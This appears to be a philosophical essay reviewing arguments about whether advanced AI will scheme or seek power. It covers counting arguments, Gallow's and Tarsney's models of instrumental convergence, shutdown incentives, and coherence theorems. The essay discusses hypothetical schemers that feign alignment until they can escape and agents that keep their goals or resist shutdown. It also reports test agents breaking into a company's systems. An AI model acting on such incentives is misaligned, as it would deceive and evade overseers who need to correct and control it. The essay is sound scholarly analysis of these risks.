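In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discusses in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share our aims while planning to gain power for some other purpose. It could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly any such goal might give it a reason to behave well until it could escape. A system that isn't a schemer must have more specific motives, so there are more possible schemers. The conclusion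 is that training will probably produce one.

Belrose and Pope compare this with an argument whose conclusion we know is false. Suppose a neural network has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it ten new ones. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. All 1,024 are compatible with the training labels. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost never get all ten right. But good networks label most new photographs correctly. Training strongly favours some ways of extending what a network has learned, so counting the possible extensions is a very bad way to predict which one we will get.

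Some defenders reply that networks do well on new data partly because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples without learning the general pattern. Nobody has spent that long learning to prevent scheming. Researchers can also detect overfitting by testing a network on photographs it hasn't seen, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised. The success of ordinary machine learning is therefore weaker evidence about scheming than it first appears. This reply gives a reason to worry about detection, but it doesn't make counting goals any more reliable.

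Others say that Belrose and Pope are attacking an argument nobody makes. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay by Turner, notes that prominent defenders such as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger don't endorse counting functions, meaning every possible rule from inputs to outputs. One could instead count the settings of a network's internal parameters, which is better because it is closer to what training does. Many different settings produce the same simple rule, so this method gives simple rules more weight and no longer predicts that networks will label new photographs at random. Defenders who use it also have to know which goals are simple for a network to represent and easy for training to reach, and they can't learn this just by counting goals.

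Carlsmith's report distinguishes a strict counting argument, which treats the possible goals as about equally likely, from a "hazy" one. The hazy argument is only that we should take scheming seriously, since many kinds of goals would lead to it and we don't know how training selects among them. This is more reasonable, because if we know nothing about how a machine picks balls from an urn, it would be rash to assume that it will pick the only white one. But the hazy argument doesn't give a particular probability, and it becomes weaker as we learn how training selects goals.

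Ignorance alone does not justify treating a learned goal as a random draw in which every goal is equally likely. Dreamland shows why, since we get one answer if we count twelve ways of counting sheep as twelve options and another if we count them as one. Training does involve randomness, because developers usually set a network's initial parameters at random and shuffle the data. This could justify assigning probabilities to the resulting goals, but those probabilities would depend on the data, the rewards and the network's design. Thorstad similarly objects that theorems which assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

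An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows how much the training data can matter. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Running to the right fitted the training as well as the intended goal of reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers had to know that the coin's position was the cause. Counting the goals compatible with the original training would not have shown which one the agent would learn, or how little new data could change the result.

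## Decision theory for an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner's theorems describe agents that collect rewards step by step. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, lets us ask a similar question more generally: how much can we predict about a rational agent's choices if we have no idea what it wants? In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow argues that we can predict a little, but not enough to expect a catastrophe. Tarsney finds more truth in the claim that such an agent would seek power. Both treat the agent's goals as randomly drawn to represent our ignorance of them, and neither argues that training produces goals at random.

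### Sia and her random desires

Gallow calls his agent Sia. A "world" in his model is one way all of history could turn out. The number D(W) measures how well a world W satisfies Sia's desires, meaning her final goals. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Since we don't know D, Gallow spreads probabilities over the forms it could take, subject to three conditions:

1. Our average estimate of D(W) is the same for every world. Call it μ.
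2. Our probabilities are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to be worth 5 more than μ as 5 less.
3. The values of different worlds are independent, so learning that Sia loves one world tells us nothing about how she feels about any other.

He thinks someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should find these conditions natural, because favouring some desires over others would mean guessing what an intelligent agent wants.

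Gallow also has to decide how much detail a world includes. Suppose Sia wants to calculate the decimals of pi, and can either carry on or take a break to turn humanity into computers. If worlds record only the final number of digits, Sia can't care about the interruption itself, but Gallow's worlds also record what she chose, so she might. He calls choices described in this much detail "grand world" decisions, and argues that real agents face them.

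In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If a set of desires favours the first act, moving each value to the same distance on the other side of μ gives an equally likely set that favours the second act by the same margin.

With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, while each of the other two leads to one of two worlds, depending on a coin toss. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two values, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. Sia chooses an act only if it beats both rivals, which favours the act whose value varies most. If the values of all the worlds follow the same bell curve, she chooses the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. This is Gallow's first bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias is limited, and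 the certain act's greater variability also makes it the most likely to be the worst of the three. Gallow proves that in a choice among n acts, she has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of choosing each one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

The other two biases arise when Sia makes a series of choices. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should do this. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another choice later looks better. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that. Ulysses, for example, wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A resolute Ulysses would simply decide to sail past, while a sophisticated one would expect to change his mind, so he would ask his crew to tie him to the mast.

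Suppose Sia can have one of ten prizes. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. There are ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia takes the first prize one time in ten. This holds whether she is resolute or sophisticated, because either way she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Other things being equal, she is biased towards options that give her more choices later.

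By a similar comparison, Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will have to choose between a and b. If she keeps her present desires, she will take whichever she now prefers, but if she adopts certain new ones, she will take a. Keeping her desires therefore gives her the better of two worlds by her present standard, while changing them gives her a third world, in which she has the new desires and takes a. If the values she now assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires has a two-in-three chance of being the better choice. Gallow allows for exceptions. If Sia's only goal is to press the left-hand button as often as possible, and pressing the right-hand one would change her goal in a way that led to many more left-hand presses, she should let her goal change.

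*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Gallow's result assumes that Sia judges the whole future by her present desires, so giving them up counts as a loss if it makes the future worse by that standard. Someone who rejects this assumption could also reject the bias toward keeping one's desires.

### Why Gallow does not expect a catastrophe

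Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we can begin to see an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence. Gallow thinks the three biases he identifies give this at most weak support. By a bias he means only that Sia is more likely to make a choice than she would be if she picked at random. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if she is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

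This comparison suits the bias against chance better than the bias towards having more choices, which can be very strong. In the game with ten prizes, Sia waits nine times in ten. Gallow's better argument is that the biases don't clearly favour the actions people fear. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them could depend on how they respond, and so involve more chance than leaving them alone. Such a world might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. Humans might try to change her desires, but they might also help to satisfy them.

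Keeping more choices open can lower an agent's chance of surviving. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, since she can stop before any of the ten rounds or never stop, and ten of them begin with playing. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she will usually play the first round, even though playing all ten would give her only about a 16% chance of surviving.

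Some people have suggested to Gallow that these complications matter less for a superintelligence, because it could acquire resources and technology at little cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this is a claim about Sia's desires, which we are supposed to know nothing about. His reply is only partly convincing, because how long a task takes and how likely it is to fail depend on an agent's abilities, even though how much the agent minds spending a day on it depends on its desires.

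### Objections to Gallow's model

In June 2023, Gallow posted a draft of the paper for feedback under the title *Instrumental Convergence?* One commenter asked whether nearly every goal except suicide gives an agent a reason to survive. Gallow answered that, given any plan in which Sia preserves herself and any other plan, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

Another commenter described a world that lasts for a million steps, in which an agent can gain technology or resources early and use them later to control more of what happens. The commenter expected most agents with random goals to do this. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in that case. There might be more plans that begin with getting better technology, which would favour getting it, but those plans might also leave more to chance. He was confident only that, given any two complete plans, a resolute Sia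 is equally likely to prefer either one.

The commenter answered that we can't work out how likely Sia is to take a particular first step by comparing complete plans two at a time. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world, and another begins by improving Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either plan, even if almost every plan that is best for some set of desires begins by improving technology. In the game with ten prizes, for example, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet nine of the ten plans begin the same way.

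The commenter also proposed a case without either of the effects Gallow mentioned. Every action's result would be certain, and Sia would have the same number of actions with or without the technology. The technology would only make each change ten times larger.

The objection succeeds against Gallow's argument about survival. If ninety-nine plans keep Sia alive and one doesn't, she can be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans and still be very likely to choose one that keeps her alive. But the objection doesn't show that technology is convergent in the commenter's revised example. If Sia has equally many possible histories with and without technology, and their values are independent, the best one is equally likely to be in either group. Larger changes are an advantage only if the values she assigns to different histories are related in some way.

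Other commenters objected to Gallow's third condition, independence, because they thought an agent would usually value similar worlds similarly. One suggested replacing it with a Gaussian process, a way of generating random values in which neighbouring points can have similar values.

For example, suppose Sia cares only about the final position of a dial, which starts at 0. With her bare hands she can leave it at −1, 0 or 1, and with a motor she can leave it at −10, 0 or 10. If the values of all the positions are independent, the motor gives her no advantage, since she has three options either way. Now suppose instead that neighbouring positions are worth nearly the same to her, while −10, 0 and 10 are far enough apart to have independent values. Every position she can reach by hand is then worth about as much to her as 0. With the motor, there is a two-in-three chance that her best option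 is −10 or 10 rather than 0. Otherwise, having the motor leaves her at most slightly worse off.

This makes a much better case for technology and resources than Gallow's model does. But it relies on an assumption about what Sia considers similar. If she cared only about whether the dial showed an odd or even number, she could get either with her bare hands but only an even number with the motor. The same difficulty arose with Thorstad's Dreamland, which offers twelve options or one depending on whether the agent cares about the differences between its states.

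Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find, and asked anyone who objects to it to name the one they would use instead. That is a fair request if the claim is that most goals favour seeking power. One commenter rejected the idea of "most goals" as arbitrary, and said that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. Gallow reached a similar conclusion, that we need careful empirical work on which desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have.

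### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how the random goals arise. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of its possible choices and the chance events that might follow, until it reaches one of finitely many final outcomes. Each strategy for the whole tree produces a lottery, which gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney also assumes, controversially, that the agent maximises expected utility.

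A random agent is one whose utility function comes from a probability distribution with three properties. It is symmetric, meaning that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes produces an equally likely utility function. It is regular, meaning that it rules out no region of possible utility functions. It also assigns zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals. Tarsney does not require the utilities to be independent. But symmetry still means we can't assume that similar outcomes have more closely related values than very different ones, so the commenters' point about similar worlds applies to his model too.

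He then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose we rank the situations an agent could put itself in, for instance by how much power they give it. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between any two ranked situations is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

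For Tarsney, power is the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. He gives four definitions of when situation A gives an agent more power than situation B:

| Definition | When A gives more power than B | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more. | Strict |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction. | Absolute |
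| Permuted inclusion | A meets the condition for inclusion once we swap some of the outcomes' labels in B. | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A meets the condition for interiority once we swap some of the outcomes' labels in B. | Strict |

The result for inclusion is the easiest to prove. Suppose A lets the agent have tea or coffee, and B lets it have only tea. If it prefers coffee, it chooses A. If it prefers tea, it can get tea either way, so it chooses between A and B at random. If we ignore ties, each preference is equally likely by symmetry, so the agent chooses A with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

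The general proof has the same structure. The agent can't do worse with A, because A contains everything in B. To show that some agents do strictly better, take any lottery that A offers and B doesn't. Because agents can also randomise between strategies, the set of lotteries in B is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees that some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions will do the same, and regularity gives this group a positive probability. The random agent is therefore more likely to choose A.

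Interiority gives a stronger result because every agent with any goals does strictly better in A than in B. Suppose the agent in B is stuck with a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes, while in A it can move up to 5 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected value in B is 0.5. In A, it can raise this to 0.55 by moving 5 points from the worst outcome to the best. Any other agent could make a similar improvement, unless it valued all three outcomes equally.

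Inclusion and interiority depend on which outcomes the agent can influence. The permuted definitions depend only on the range of its influence, but they support weaker predictions. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and any agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up, even though going down gives it more power.

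### Whether these results are trivial

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it useful automatically. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is bound to be worth having. But birthday candles without drawbacks are never a disadvantage either, and nobody expects most future robots to carry them. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he gives two reasons to take them seriously, one of which is that they bear on what an agent would risk for more power. If A gives more power than B by interiority, any agent with goals would accept a sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

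Tarsney's other reason is that these definitions cover some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If it had survived, it could have obtained roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority. Free information also gives it more power, since it can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. More money or energy may also help it to pursue whatever goals it has, though Tarsney considers this a greater idealisation.

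Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, and he suspects that Sia might avoid improving her mind because the results would be hard to predict. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two models describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that being dead and doing nothing lead to the same outcomes. In Gallow's grand worlds they are different histories, and Sia might prefer the one in which she is dead. Tarsney's description suits an agent that cares only about something external, such as the number of paperclips, since that number is the same whether the agent is idle or switched off. Gallow's description is more general because it also covers agents that care about their own choices or existence.

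Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every choice means giving something up. An agent that takes over a company may gain money and influence but lose the chance of a quiet life. In such cases we would need a way to weigh the gains in power against the losses.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of power

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could do this for every random agent. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, the agent has these options:

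- Option A lets it remove one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3.
- Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Option A lets it remove the outcome it dislikes, for an expected utility of 1. Option B lets it raise the probability of one good outcome to 1/2, for an expected utility of 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so the agent chooses A.

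Now consider a hard-to-please agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. With A, it removes one of the outcomes it doesn't care about and gets an expected value of 1/3. With B, it raises the probability of the outcome it wants and gets 1/2, so it chooses B.

In both cases, we can treat the outcomes symmetrically by making each one equally likely to be the exception. Random agents will nearly always choose A if nearly all of them are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. Neither option is therefore more powerful in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing more about the agent's goals.

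More generally, A is better exactly when the utilities of the agent's second and third favourite outcomes add up to more than those of its favourite and least favourite. If the four utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens half the time.

A numerical measure of power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers one that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. A and B both score 31/48. But if most agents are easy to please, they will overwhelmingly choose A. The measure doesn't distinguish between being able to prevent the worst outcome and being able to promote the best one, which is the difference that matters to these agents.

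### When an agent could control almost everything

Prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, both agents in the four-outcome example could get the maximum expected utility of 1. They would no longer have to choose between preventing the worst outcome and promoting the best.

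No agent will have absolute power in practice, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose option C lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The agent that is hard to please gets 0.97 from C, compared with 1/2 from B. The agent that is easy to please gets 0.99 from C but still chooses A, which gives it 1. Tarsney makes an exception for agents like this, whose prospects are already very good without more power.

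He also makes an exception for agents that would have to give up a lot to gain power. Suppose an agent can give up option B to try for absolute power, and that failing would be worth nothing to it. The hard-to-please agent expects 1/2 from B, so it should try if its chance of success is greater than 1/2. The easy-to-please agent expects 5/6 from B, so it needs a chance greater than 5/6. If it had option A instead, it would have no reason to try.

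The result therefore depends on what the world is like when advanced AI arrives. A system that could easily defeat all opposition might find near-absolute power tempting for almost any goal. If many people and AI systems can resist one another, even the most powerful may have no hope of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks that, in that case, knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal may be of little help in predicting what AI systems will do.

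### Aversion, rivalry and the source of goals

An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, just as some people refuse to lie even when lying would get them what they want. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence. It need not rule out weak or strict convergence, because if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it. But developers can train systems to have such an aversion, and if we know they have tried, we are no longer ignorant in the way this reply requires.

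Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would happily go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get what they want limits everyone else's. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity, we would need to know when AI systems and people will be in this position. Tarsney leaves this for future work.

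He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to random. Training might predictably make the systems averse to seeking power, or give them goals that make their power harmless. But he points out that a tendency to seek power might not need to be very strong to be concerning, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would already be alarming. Gallow's biases could matter for the same reason, if any of them made a catastrophic choice even moderately likely.

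### Goals that take time

*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow without using random goals. It argues that an early shutdown is bad for an agent whose goal takes time to achieve. This argument depends only on the goal itself, so Gallow's failure to find a general bias towards survival doesn't affect it.

The paper expresses the expected loss from human intervention as a discount. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system's expected output is 100 units of work if nobody interferes. A 5% chance of an intervention that would reduce this by 60 units gives a discount of 0.05 × 60 = 3, leaving an expected output of 97. Reducing the chance to 1% would lower the discount to 0.6, a gain of 2.4 units. The system has a reason to do this only if the effort and risk involved would reduce its expected output by less than 2.4 units.

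The argument doesn't cover every goal that takes time. A system might be able to hand its task to someone else, or start a process that no longer needs it. It might also expect people to correct its mistakes. If it would lose 5 units on average from the mistakes they caught, and 3 from their interventions, it would do better with their oversight. Oversight can also benefit a system that is unsure what its goal should be and could learn this from being corrected.

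This reply to Gallow is sound, but it applies only to systems whose goals require them to keep running and that expect to gain nothing from correction. Gallow's Sia could want almost anything, including a history in which she is switched off tomorrow. How common the systems covered by the reply will be depends on what developers build. *The Veto Variable* also concedes that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size can show that an agent has an incentive, but is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

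## Whether capable AI must be goal-directed

Gallow and Tarsney both start with an agent that has goals and ask what it would do. Neither shows that an advanced AI system will have goals. A system might answer very hard questions without pursuing any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis would then not apply to it. Some writers argue that becoming more competent pushes systems towards having goals. Others expect people to build goal-directed systems because they are useful, in which case developers would have more freedom to build other kinds of systems instead.

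### What it means to have a goal

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Whether it wants to win depends on what "want" means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and work out which move would be best. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour in this way.

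*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, proposes a similar test, by which behaviour is goal-directed if thinking of it as aimed at a goal helps us predict it. We could describe a rock as wanting to stay where it is, but we wouldn't learn anything new about the rock.

A more demanding sense of "goal" concerns what happens inside the system. Stockfish scores the positions its moves could lead to and looks for moves that lead to high scores. It has a goal in this sense because it represents a result and uses that representation to choose what to do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates why the inside matters with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants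 to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, two AI systems with different internals could behave identically in every test and differently afterwards.

"Wanting" can also mean a conscious state, something a creature feels. Stockfish almost certainly wants nothing in this sense.

The argument from power-seeking depends on predicting what a system will do when it has a real chance to gain power, a situation that developers can rarely test safely. A prediction made from Dennett's intentional stance would be enough if it held up in that situation. The main reason to expect it to hold up would be evidence that the system represents outcomes beyond its immediate task and chooses actions for their effect on those outcomes. The argument does not require the system to be conscious.

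In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether the chess engine Stockfish wants to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." An essay in The Hinternet objects that the answer matters for prediction. It accuses people like Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating from claiming that AI systems are likely to develop malign intentions to claiming that it is irrelevant whether they do. The essay ties wanting to consciousness, and to René Descartes's description of a thinking thing as one that doubts, wills, imagines and senses.

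The essay is right that the disagreement is about more than word choice. We can predict that Stockfish will play strong moves by assuming only that it picks moves that tend to win. Predicting that it would stop someone from switching it off also requires assuming that it knows about the switch and that its goal covers what happens away from the board. Consciousness wouldn't give it that knowledge or that goal. If Stockfish had feelings but represented only chess positions, it still couldn't do anything about the switch. An unconscious system that represented the switch, and expected to lose if someone pressed it, might try to prevent that.

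Consciousness could still matter indirectly. For example, if conscious systems tended to value their own survival for its own sake, they would have a reason to resist shutdown that other systems lack, but someone would have to show that they have this tendency. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore set consciousness aside, though they still have to address how far a system's goals extend beyond the task it was built for.

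### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. It accepts each offer, and after three swaps it has A again and is 3 poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money. Omohundro's traveller, who drove in circles between three cities, wasted fuel in the same way.

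Nobody wants to own a system that does this, so we might expect developers and competition to get rid of such systems. The coherence argument extends this thought to a much stronger conclusion. It relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
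- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give it B.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

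According to the coherence argument, an agent that violates any of these conditions is open to sure losses, like the agent that swaps A, B and C, and advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers because they will be good at avoiding such losses. The argument is supposed to explain why expected utility theory applies to machines. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care that the theory is popular with academics.

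### Incomplete preferences without losses

Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems cited for this argument establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Other results show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money for certain, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding policies that some other policy beats, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed trades meant to exploit any agent that violates the four conditions, but his arguments rely on further assumptions about how the agent responds to them.

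Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness because she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

A trader might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She starts with the egg and the dollar, and he offers her the album in exchange for both. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has to the album. He then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album, and she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

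However, nothing in her preferences forces her to accept both offers. She can adopt the policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

Thornley proves that such a policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent turned down A earlier and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B. If the agent also preferred B to C, choosing C would go against its preferences. But it would then prefer A to both, and an agent that planned ahead would have taken A earlier.

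Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either. Thornley concludes that the risk of exploitation gives us little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales, however, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how a system behaves, whatever goes on inside it.

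Preferential gaps could matter for safety. If an AI had a gap between being switched off and staying on, a small benefit from staying on would not make it prefer that option. But an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be dangerous. The woman who can't choose between the egg and the album may easily prefer a million dollars to nothing. Refuting the coherence argument therefore doesn't show that advanced AI will lack goals or won't seek power, and Carlsmith never assumed in his version of the argument from power-seeking that such AI would maximise expected utility.

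### Losses that an agent can afford

Bales accepts that agents that violate some of the conditions can be exploited, but denies that advanced AI will necessarily remove every such weakness. He also points out that nobody has found a way to impose a sure loss on agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets something it values for its penny, even though the second payment may seem excessive.

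Successful organisations often have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The agent that lost money by swapping had the same preferences, yet companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets. Perhaps few people can exploit them, or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the risk of exploitation.

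An AI system loses money through inconsistent preferences only if someone knows about them and can offer the right series of trades, or if events happen to produce such a series. Most exploitation in ordinary life works through threats, false information or superior knowledge, and an expected utility maximiser is open to all of these. Developers might do better to make a system harder to deceive than to make its preferences consistent. Keeping every preference consistent in a detailed model of the world would also take an enormous amount of computation.

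Bales's objections are compatible with the weaker conclusion that pressure to avoid losses will make systems behave more like expected utility maximisers, mainly in situations where inconsistency would cause the largest losses. A trading system, for example, might become very consistent about money while remaining inconsistent about everything else.

### Whether all behaviour is coherent

Shah makes a different objection. He thinks that even if the coherence argument worked, it wouldn't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes, at the moment it makes it, and 0 to everything else. But the robot isn't trying to achieve anything, and it has no use for money or power.

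Even the agent that swaps A, B and C can count as coherent. It may have wanted C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and thought each change well worth paying 1 for. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been exploited. We can rule out such explanations only by assuming something about what the agent cares about, and that assumption doesn't follow from the theorem.

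Shah adds that the theorem has little content in a world without uncertainty. Independence and continuity are about gambles, so they would not apply, and the other two conditions require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if this alone implied that an AI would take over. The risk depends on which outcomes a system ranks highly, and a consistent ranking can put any outcome at the top. Shah does expect goal-directed behaviour from most systems that contain an explicit utility function, because a function simple enough to write down is likely to describe a recognisable goal.

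Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also distinguishes being coherent from looking coherent. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently, then both the assistant and its developers have a reason to correct this.

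Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. Suppose a system sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start valuing some peculiar sequence of red and blue balls. It will then pursue roughly what it pursued before, but with less waste. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this effect is. She notes that people still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

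This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah showed that coherence is irrelevant to how AI systems will behave, but it doesn't refute his main claim. Grace's system already has preferences about balls, and becoming more consistent makes it better at getting them. She hasn't shown that a system without preferences about future outcomes would develop them.

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that training supplies the missing interest in results. Reinforcement learning usually scores a system on the results of its actions, so a strategy that goes in circles scores badly. A system that preferred circular trades or particular twitches would not survive such training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, which Yudkowsky says agents without coherent preferences could not have done.

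Another participant in the discussion separates the claim that AI systems will care about outcomes from the claim that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will behave as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Coherence is relevant only to the second claim. The participant accepts Yudkowsky's point about training as one way to support the first claim, but says that writers on AI risk have often made that claim without defending it.

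To show the difference, the participant imagines a classroom of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with the most pretend money and only want share prices to show their favourite numbers. Anyone who wanted to make money could do so easily, but nobody wants to. Someone else objects that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who do care about it, which is true if a few such traders are present. Competition for a resource favours agents that pursue it consistently, but whether AI systems compete like this depends partly on what developers and customers reward. A company that sells an assistant has reason to reward it for staying within its instructions as well as for getting results.

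Yudkowsky's reply therefore rests the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed on how developers train their systems, rather than on theorems about preferences. The evidence from training is considerable, since developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning on long tasks whose results a computer can check. But a system can learn to pursue whatever result its current task requires without having any goal that lasts from one task to the next. Breaking into a company's servers during a test takes sustained planning, and a system could do this with or without such a goal.

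### Goals by necessity or by choice

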